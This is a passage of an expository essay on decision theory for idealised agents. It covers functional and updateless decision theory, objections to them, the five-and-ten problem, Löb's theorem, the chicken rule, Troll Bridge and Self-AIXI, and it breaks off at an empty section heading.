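After the toss, paying costs the agent 100 dollars and causes no good outcome. Paying isn't evidence of a good outcome either, because the agent has already seen the coin. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore both recommend keeping the money. Yet an agent that follows either theory would have signed a binding contract to pay if someone had offered one before the toss.

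In a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed a way for an agent to pay without a contract. An updateless agent judges its choices with its prior, the credences it had before it observed anything. In the version best suited to the mugging, it uses the prior to value each policy, picks the best one, and then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has actually observed. Seeing tails determines which of the policy's actions the agent takes, but doesn't change the value of any policy.

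This can sound like a refusal to learn, a worry William MacAskill raises about a related theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines someone who starts out thinking that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, but she should obviously order the hummus. Demski, replying beneath the essay, points out that an updateless agent uses the prior to rank policies, not sandwiches. Suppose her prior credence that she will prefer avocado is 0.7, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always ordering avocado then has an expected value of 0.7, while ordering whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1.

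The example shows when updating and not updating agree. Let *o* be an observation and π a policy. The value of the policy is

*V*(π) = Σ Cr(*o*) × *V*(*o*, π)

where *V*(*o*, π) is what the agent can expect if it has policy π and observes *o*. Usually the chance of an observation doesn't depend on the policy, and what happens after it depends only on what the policy says for that observation. The agent can then maximise each term separately, which is what an updating agent does. In the mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the policy says for tails, so the terms no longer separate.

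### The case for judging policies

Few people feel much pull towards paying the mugger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the case for policies with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which many people do think the agent should pay. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city, but only if she will hand over 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, though she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, being left behind is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest travellers equally often, the policies are worth:

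- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Don't pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Once the traveller is in the city, neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives her a reason to pay. If she can foresee that, she can't honestly promise the money, and the driver will almost certainly leave her behind.

She could try to bind herself in advance, but that takes foresight and may cost money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself to an act is rational, so is behaving predictably as though one had. They add that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would stop using causal decision theory for future problems of this kind, and they doubt that a correct theory would recommend its own replacement. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that the agent would rewrite itself and don't consider this irrational. Judging policies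 also removes the evidential agent's reason to pay to avoid free information, since an agent that acts on the best policy need not worry about what its later self will do with the information.

### Intervening on the procedure

Functional decision theory is the best-known attempt to turn this idea into a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed it, treat the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and observations and returns an act. The agent should ask which output of this function would lead to the best result.

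The rule resembles the causal modeller's treatment of Susan's smoking, where setting one variable left everything before it unchanged. For Newcomb's problem, the model needs four equations:

- output = *f*(beliefs, observations)
- act = output
- prediction = output, with probability 0.99
- contents of the opaque box = *f*(prediction)

A causal agent deletes the second equation and sets the act by hand, so the prediction stays as it was. A functional agent deletes the first and sets the output, which changes both the act and the prediction. One box is then worth 990,000 dollars and both boxes 11,000, the same figures as on the evidential calculation. In symbols, let do(...) mark the variable that the agent sets, let *x* be its observation, and let E stand for expected utility. The two rules are:

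- Causal: choose the *a* that maximises E[utility | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*]
- Functional: choose the *a* that maximises E[utility | do(output on *x* = *a*)]

A causal agent adds the observation *x* to its beliefs and then compares acts, while a functional agent uses *x* only to identify which output to set. If the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, causal and evidential agents both take the extra 1,000 dollars. A functional agent reasons that if its output on seeing a full box were "take both", the predictor would probably have left the box empty, so it takes only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets the whole policy at once, but they think this changes the recommended choice only in some problems with several agents.

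An exact copy of the agent works like a predictor. Suppose the two sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's winnings are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Defect | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A causal agent defects because defecting earns it 1,000 dollars more whatever its copy does. The copy reasons in the same way, so each leaves with 1,000 dollars. A functional agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that its copy also runs, so it compares only the cases where both act alike. It cooperates because each then gets 1,000,000 dollars instead of 1,000.

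An evidential agent would cooperate too, so this dilemma can't tell the two theories apart. A stranger one does. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- She has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter.
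- She has termites and won't pay on receiving it.

When the letter arrives, an evidential agent pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house is sound. But paying does nothing to protect the house. If *t* is the chance of termites, a homeowner who would pay loses 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) on average, while one who would refuse loses only 1,000,000*t*. Functional and causal agents both refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Eells's tickle defence does not help here, since the evidential agent pays even if it knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly.

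They object that causal decision theory breaks too many connections. At his point of balance, the man in Damascus valued each city at 4.5, although Death's book was 90% accurate and he would probably die in either. Suppose someone offers him a coin whose toss Death can't predict. Using it to pick his city would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 50%. Yet on his causal calculation, following the coin is also worth 4.5, so he wouldn't pay anything for it. A functional agent values staying at 1, going at 0 and following the coin at 4.5, so it would pay. Causal theorists have disputed such examples. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says he knows of no case in which causal decision theory, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict.

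### Subjunctive dependence

The functional agent treats the prediction as changing with its output but holds Susan's lesion fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce subjunctive dependence to justify this distinction. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 on each, though neither affects the other. Someone who learned that the first calculator showed 7,336 could be confident that the second would too.

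Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's result depends on it in both ways, because if the calculator had shown something else, she would have written something else. A mere correlation involves neither kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

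| What varies with what | Causal dependence | Subjunctive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note with the calculator's result | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate forecast with the output of the agent's procedure | No | Yes |
| Susan's lesion with the output of her procedure | No | No |

A predictor builds a model of the agent and uses it to predict what the agent will do, so her forecast belongs in the second row. The lesion doesn't depend on Susan's reasoning, so she can smoke. A functional agent therefore takes one box and also smokes. Neither of the older theories, in its standard form, recommends both choices.

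### Functions that could not have answered differently

A mathematical function can't return two outputs for the same input. If the agent's procedure returns "one box", it is as impossible for it to return "both boxes" as it is for 6,288 + 1,048 to equal 5. A functional agent still has to work out what would follow if the procedure did return "both boxes". The theory therefore needs counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" clause could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them the theory's main drawback.

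Schwarz explains why the lack is serious. When mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition. By that standard, if the procedure had returned "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million. He also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the rules of probability, because the agent would stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Nobody has said what else should stay the same under the supposition. If the procedure gave a different answer to this problem, it might also give different answers to others, and the agent might then choose an act here because a changed answer to another problem would do some good there.

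Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason like this. Mathematicians ask what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. People can also often tell how others' expectations of them would change if they themselves were different. And causal decision theory takes a causal model as given, without specifying how the agent gets it. Functional decision theory can likewise take as given a model of what depends on the procedure's output.

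The parallel is limited because, as the two admit, statisticians have methods for discovering causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has comparable methods for subjunctive dependence. An experimenter can make some people smoke and others abstain, but can't make one function return two outputs for the same input.

Most agents may not need counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that the phrase "my decision procedure" is ambiguous. "The mayor might have been taller" can mean that the same person might have been taller, or that a taller person might have won the election. Similarly, "if my procedure had returned both boxes" can mean "if I had used a procedure that returns both boxes", which is possible. The agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it runs and stays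 certain of this while supposing a different output. Few people know themselves that well, but a program that can read its own source code might, and researchers first developed the theory for such agents. If the program can also prove what it will output, supposing a different output contradicts one of its theorems.

Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for these agents. Philosophers have extended the usual theories of counterfactuals to include impossible worlds, and have built causal-style models with mathematical facts among the variables. Kocurek develops a third approach, in which the agent reinterprets the words of the supposition instead of imagining an impossible world. The theorist describing the agent still uses ordinary logic, and the agent's credences obey the rules of probability as the theorist states them. This answers Schwarz's second worry but helps less with the others,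 because someone still has to say which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek grants that this depends on context.

His possible reading also fits the case of a predictor better than that of an exact copy, which was one of the cases that made the impossible supposition attractive. If the agent had used a different procedure, a predictor who studied the agent would have made a different forecast. But a copy in another room might have kept the old procedure, and then the agent would have no reason to expect the copy to cooperate.

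### Which processes run the same procedure

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, the agent has to know where else its procedure runs. MacAskill doubts that this question always has an answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The calculator computes a different function if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function in another notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physical process is the same in both cases. Whether a predictor runs the agent's procedure may likewise depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's notes or computer.

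MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't run anything like the agent's procedure. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. This looks like a mere correlation, so a functional agent should take both boxes, although one-boxing was supposed to be part of the theory's appeal. In an intermediate case, a lesion affects the agent's choice and also the money in the box, either directly or through a person who looks at the lesion and fills the box. If this person were made gradually simpler, the theory's advice would at some point switch from one box to two, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that such a small physical change could matter so much.

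Demski replies that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because "functional decision theory" was meant as an umbrella for several theories. He thinks other decision theories face the same indeterminacy and that functional decision theory is at least an attempt to address it. He prefers to defend updateless choice, which he considers well defined for any problem that can be drawn as a single-player game tree. The tree shows how the outcome depends on the policy, so the agent doesn't have to work out which processes run its procedure.

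This is a good defence of the updateless rule, but it moves MacAskill's question to an earlier stage. Whoever draws the tree for the Scottish agent has to decide whether the forecast would change with the agent's policy, and the rule can't help with that decision because it applies only once the tree exists.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which all of the theory's assumptions hold. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor also left a note, which says that she was predicted to take the right box and that the bomb is therefore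 in the left one.

Causal and evidential agents pay the 100 dollars, while a functional agent takes the left box and burns. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars. A person whose policy is to take the left box even when it contains a bomb will almost never find one there, so her policy costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, compared with 100 dollars for the other policy. Taking the left box is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10²⁶.

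MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will yield should take the act that yields the most.

Demski answers that the story specifies the predictor's error rate, so it describes many outcomes besides the one with the bomb. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare under that process. Among a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one burns and the rest save 100 dollars. One might compare the unlucky person to a gambler who takes a bet at very good odds and loses, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad.

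But a gambler can't withdraw the bet once the dice have landed, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take the other box. The comparison works only if she is already committed to her policy, which is the point in dispute.

Another commenter, who favours the updateless view, concedes that a version of the bomb argument succeeds against applying that view to human beings. The commenter also notes that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated person sees a bomb. If she does, the real person may be unable to tell whether she is the simulated one, which could give even a causal agent a reason to take the left box.

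### What counts as doing well

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it tend to get more of what they want. Schwarz responds with a case in which a blackmailer threatens to reveal something that would ruin a man unless he pays one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely threatens anyone else. Functional decision theory can tell the man to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", and thinks he would be insane not to pay.

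In such cases, whether a functional agent refuses depends on how often the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer and how much she demands. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, exposure costs 1,000,000 dollars and the blackmailer wants 1,000. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses 900 dollars on average and a payer loses 1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows that this is one of her mistakes. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. For a demand of one dollar, the threshold falls to one in a million.

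Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he denies that this is the right test of a rational act. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Causal agents usually do better on that test, because someone who has received the letter does better by paying. He admits he can't prove that his test is the better one.

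The other side can't easily prove its case either. Anyone can invent a predictor who rewards people for following a particular theory, or for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They acknowledge having no precise definition of fairness. Causal theorists can object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this standard, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

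Functional agents can also do worse than causal agents in a problem that doesn't single them out. In Schwarz's example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and is miserable, while a causal agent stays childless and content. One of Schwarz's readers objects that the father can't have faced quite the same choice unless the father's own existence also depended on it. Schwarz answers that the man only needs some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

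Schwarz also suggests that an engineer could get the benefits in a different way, by building a causal agent with different desires. An agent that cares about other people would cooperate with its copy, and one that would rather see a blackmailer exposed than submit to her would refuse to pay. However, this changes what the agent wants, and Parfit's traveller would need to want to keep her promise for its own sake.

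### Verdicts as commitments

The argument about results depends partly on what a decision theory is meant to judge. MacAskill separates the question of which act is right from that of what sort of agent to be. A causal theorist can answer both, as with the disposition to take one box. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but being someone who cooperates may still have better consequences, for instance because other people can tell and will offer more chances to cooperate.

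Three forum posts that link to MacAskill's critique show that the argument continued in the summer of 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* appeared on 29 June, *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* on 3 July, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* on 8 July. (LessWrong is the forum where Dai published his proposal.)

Much of the disagreement disappears if one reads the theory's verdicts as commitments. Causal theorists already accept that an agent should commit to paying the mugger if it gets the chance before the toss. They can say the same about the traveller's promise. They can even say it about the bomb, because an agent who makes the commitment before the predictor acts accepts a tiny risk to save 100 dollars.

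The hard case is an agent that never had the chance to commit. Suppose it first hears of the mugger after the coin has landed tails. A causal theorist will say that it made no commitment and owes nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should do what it would have committed to doing. Calling the theory an account of commitment doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does clarify that they disagree about whether a commitment the agent would have made can bind it like one it did make.

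### An agent that values its own policies

Researchers have begun to build simple agents that evaluate policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests one on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose world may be too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, instead of averaging over them as an ordinary agent would. It values each policy by the worst result that any hypothesis in the set predicts, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

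Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. If *f* gives the reward for each possible history, the member's value is

λ × E[*f*] + *b*

where E[*f*] is the average reward under μ. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from the distribution but adds the value they would have had to *b*. One can see the effect in the counterfactual mugging. After tails, a paying agent would keep 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 in the offset for the heads that never came, and add 0.5 × (−100) for the tails that did. The total is 4,950 before rescaling, so it would still pay. The rule for learning thus preserves the agent's original ranking of its policies, as an updateless agent does by not updating.

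In the Newcomb experiment, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and the clear box always holds 1. The agent's policy is a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this probability and forecasts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With perfect accuracy this equals *p*, and with an accuracy of 0.5 it is 0.5 whatever the policy. The average reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 × (1 − *p*) for the clear box, which simplifies to

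*p*(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

The reward rises with *p* when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it.

| Accuracy (α) | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The agent represents the dependence with a separate set of hypotheses for each policy. For each candidate value of *p*, it calculates what the predictor would forecast and what reward would follow. It then adopts the best *p* and draws its act at random with that probability.

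Aryal and colleagues found that the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. They had given the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the forecast depends on *p*, so it had nothing to learn and its worst-case rule had no uncertainty to guard against. An ordinary expected-value calculation over policies would have produced the same choices. Bell and colleagues' learners had a harder task because they had to estimate the value of their acts from rewards alone. Aryal and colleagues' experiment therefore confirms that an agent can use a correct model of how the world responds to its policy, but doesn't test whether it could learn such a model.

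Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, including a version in which the two cities have different payoffs. In some of these problems the best policy is a mixture of acts, which the agent can choose because its candidate policies include intermediate probabilities. Bell and colleagues' simpler learners could not settle on such probabilities.

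## How an agent can consider an act it knows it will not take

Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a separate set of hypotheses for each policy, so it could look up what would follow from any policy. An agent that has to work out the consequences from a description of the world has a harder task, because the description may include the agent itself. The agent may discover which act it will take while it is still comparing its options, and it then has to value the other acts knowing that it won't take them.

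The simplest ways of considering such an act fail. Evidential decision theory relies on conditional credences, which are undefined for an act that the agent is certain it won't do, because the ratio that defines them becomes zero divided by zero. The logician's material conditional also fails. It takes "if *A*, then *B*" to mean only that *A* is false or *B* is true, so it holds whenever *A* is false. For a walker who is going to turn left, "if I turn right, I will find gold" and "if I turn right, I will fall into a pit" are both true. Bonanno's defence of this conditional doesn't apply here, because it requires the agent to regard every option as one it might take.

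Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that the difficulty affects any deterministic agent in a deterministic world, since an accurate enough description of that world gives probability zero to every act but one. Demski and Garrabrant add that standard probability theory makes the difficulty hard to avoid, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program does with a known input. The case interests them because it shows how poorly anyone understands the consequences of acts, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They don't claim that future machines will have trouble because they know their own choices.

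### The five-and-ten problem

In their main example, an agent that cares only about money can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. The agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays the value of the note the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

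One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if it contains a proof of some statement, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Writing □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

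□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

If a system could prove "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2. This is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove, for any statement, that if the statement is provable, it is true.

Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

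1. Suppose that *P* is provable.
2. The agent will find the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it will take the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, like any material conditional with a false "if" clause.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this too, because the reasoning uses only the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove *P*.
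6. It finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *P* is true, and the agent has made no logical error. It is also true, and easy to prove from the world's code, that if the agent takes 10, it gets 10. The two statements don't conflict, because the agent isn't going to take the 10. The agent goes wrong only in using such statements to compare its options, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

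People can make equally absurd predictions about acts they won't perform. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because the 5 is the worse option anyway. But the program's absurd prediction is about the 10, so it takes the 5, and the prediction is never refuted.

The program takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default, so it might seem rigged. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for any proof about what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever act yields more according to the proof. This agent takes the 10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But that proof gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, while the spurious one hardly gets longer. If the world's code is made more complicated without changing what it does, the agent may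 find the spurious proof first.

Another repair is to remove the agent from the description of the world, substitute a program that simply takes the 10, and calculate the payoff. This gives the right answer here, but, like the causal modeller's treatment of Susan's smoking, it requires someone to decide which part of the world to replace. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can substitute a different agent has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, which is most of the task. If the world also contains a copy of the agent, the modeller must decide whether to replace the copy too.

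Soares and Fallenstein raise a further problem with cutting. In an accurate description of a machine, a great many transistors produce the act together, so it isn't a separate item. If some acts take more computation than others and the machine can overheat, a model that sets the act by hand may leave out the risk of overheating from choosing it.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Researchers have also tried to block the spurious proof with the "chicken rule". Under this rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take a given act. If it finds one, it takes that act at once.

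To see why this helps, suppose that *P* were provable. According to *P*, the agent gets 0 if it takes the 10, but the world's code shows that it gets 10. It can't get both, so together these prove that it won't take the 10. The agent finds this proof (provided it searches for such proofs somewhat longer than it searches for payoffs), and the rule makes it take the 10. Running the program then gives a proof that it takes the 10, so the system would prove both that the agent does and that it doesn't, which is impossible if the system is consistent. So *P* isn't provable, and the agent takes the 10 by default.

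A consistent agent never triggers the rule. An outsider who trusts the system can work out that the agent will take the 10. The agent can't reach this conclusion before it acts, because it would then have proved that it won't take the 5, and the rule would make it take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in people. If someone always does the opposite of what a predictor tells her she will do, the predictor can't tell her an accurate prediction.

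The drawback of this protection is that the agent must be ready to do anything, including disastrous acts. For example, if a flaw in its reasoning let it prove that it will never drink poison, the rule would make it drink the poison.

### Trying every act now and then

Most agents have credences about their acts rather than proofs. Under a version of the chicken rule for such agents, an agent that is too sure of its act should take a different one. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this as a way to implement epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every act with at least some small probability epsilon. Suppose an agent explores on 2% of occasions by picking one of the two notes at random. It then takes each note at least 1% of the time, so its conditional credences are well defined. If it faces similar choices often enough, it also learns from experience that the 10-dollar note pays 10.

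The experience matters more than the uncertainty. Imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but the damage would reduce its payoff by 20. Given that it goes right, it expects −10, so it goes left. This expectation is well defined even if the agent's credence in going right is one in a billion. But it reflects the harm done by the accident, while the agent needs to know what lies on the right path. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent, on learning that it had taken the best act, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. A little doubt doesn't get rid of spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument conditional on facing it.

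Exploration avoids the cosmic-ray error because a random draw makes the agent go right while its circuits are healthy. But the agent must not be able to predict the draw. If it knew it wasn't about to explore, it could treat its exploratory acts as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its current choice.

Even unforeseen exploration can mislead an agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals something once, on a random draw, it may get away with it, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft and may see no point in punishing an anomaly. If the agent routinely stole, it wouldn't get the job. It therefore learns little from its random thefts about what would happen if it were a thief. Bell and colleagues' self-driving car had the same trouble learning what other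 drivers would do if it were always careful.

Exploration is harder to justify when the agent will face a choice only once. If the choice recurs, an early trial can be worthwhile because it improves later decisions, but in a one-time choice the random act serves only to keep the conditional credences defined.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem counts against both the chicken rule and exploration. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For an agent that reasons by proof, a bad reason can mean an inconsistency in the agent's formal system. If the system is consistent, the agent can cross safely.

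Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule and otherwise crosses unless it finds a proof of *Q*, the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose that *Q* is provable. The agent will find the proof, so it can cross only if the chicken rule makes it.
2. The chicken rule makes it cross only if it has proved that it won't cross. Since running the program then proves that it does cross, the system is inconsistent.
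3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove *Q*.

The agent finds the proof and doesn't cross. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because *Q* leaves open the possibility that the agent crosses and gets blown up. To prove that it won't cross, the agent would have to prove that its own system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

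In effect, the agent treats its own crossing as evidence that its mathematics is inconsistent. Crossing would be some evidence of this, since only a broken version of the agent would cross after finding the proof. But crossing can't make mathematics inconsistent, and the agent had no other reason to suspect that it was. The agent that feared cosmic rays made the same mistake about its circuits.

For an exploring agent, let the troll blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of a random draw. Suppose the agent crosses deliberately on a fraction *d* of occasions and through exploration on a fraction *e*. The average payoff from crossing is

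10 × (*d* − *e*) / (*d* + *e*)

An agent that never crosses deliberately gets −10 every time it crosses to explore, so it learns to stay away, while an agent that usually crosses gets 10 nearly every time and keeps crossing. Both have accurate records. If *e* is 1%, crossing looks better than staying only to an agent that already crosses deliberately more than 1% of the time.

One could object that the troll is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the payoff depends on why the agent crosses as well as on whether it does. This objection is a reasonable excuse for the exploring agent, which the troll punishes, but a weaker one for the agent that reasons by proof. If that agent's proof system is consistent, the troll would never have harmed it, and it stayed off the bridge only because of its own reasoning.

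### Credences about unfinished calculations

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, gives a reasoner credences in mathematical statements that it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. The reasoner treats its credences as market prices between 0 and 1, and keeps setting them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. "My program will take the 5" is one of these statements, so an agent can be unsure of its act until it has finished working out what to do, and can use conditional credences in the meantime.

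This frees the agent from having to know every logical truth, but it only postpones the original difficulty. As the market learns the agent's habits, the price of betting on an act the agent never takes falls towards zero. The credence conditional on that act is then a ratio of two tiny numbers, and traders have little chance to correct it, because bets on what follows from the act are never settled if the act never happens. The usual remedy is exploration, which brings back the troll problem. An agent can also let an early, less informed stage of the market decide whether to explore, but later stages can then infer that the agent isn't exploring, and the act again has negligible probability.

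### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

Another approach is to keep the agent uncertain about which policy it follows. This approach starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more credence to simpler ones, and plans its whole future accordingly. It stands outside its environment, like Alexei with his video game, and has no beliefs about itself.

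Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds such beliefs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define it with two mixtures. One, written ξ, is a weighted average of environments the agent might be in. The other, ζ, is a weighted average of policies it might be following. After a history *h*, the agent chooses

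the act *a* that maximises *V*(*h*, *a*)

where *V*(*h*, *a*) is the total reward it expects if it does *a* now, its later acts follow ζ, and its environment follows ξ. The agent therefore optimises only its present act and predicts the rest, whereas AIXI plans them all. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people are like this too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

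Suppose Self-AIXI faces the five-and-ten problem today and tomorrow, and knows that each note pays its face value. It is 90% confident that its policy is to always take the 5, and 10% confident that it is to always take the 10. If it takes the 10 today, it will conclude that its policy is to always take the 10 and expect another 10 tomorrow, for a total of 20. If it takes the 5, it expects a total of 10. It therefore takes the 10, although it was 90% confident that it wouldn't.

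Here today's act counts as evidence about tomorrow's. If the agent ignored that evidence, it would expect 5.5 tomorrow whatever it did today, and the totals would be 15.5 and 10.5. Wyeth and colleagues report that one equation in the original proposal leaves out this update, probably by accident. That equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist over a single step, while their definition makes it an evidential one.

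The agent's forecasts can become accurate only if its actual policy is one of the policies in ζ. Catt and colleagues assumed this when they argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which it holds. Constructing one is difficult because the agent computes its policy from the whole mixture, which tends to make the policy too complex to belong to the mixture.

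Wyeth and colleagues overcome this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, like an agent following the chicken rule. Any fixed answer would then be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

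They let the possible policies be everything that programs with such an oracle can compute. They prove that this set contains a mixture ζ that gives some weight to every policy in the set, and a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ. Their first theorem covers environments whose probabilities an ordinary computer can estimate to any chosen precision. The second also covers environments that use the oracle. No computer could run a reflective oracle, but a computer could approximate some of them better and better, with no way to calculate how close each approximation was.

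The theorems fill one gap in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI. The argument also requires Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy". According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown this technical condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI can also consider an act it is confident it won't take. Every environment in ξ is a function from acts to results, so it gives a result for any act, however unlikely the agent thinks that act is. This works because the agent models itself separately from its environment. It learns about its policy only from its acts and about its environment only from its observations, so it can't learn anything about a copy of itself from what it does.

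### Predicting acts and observations together

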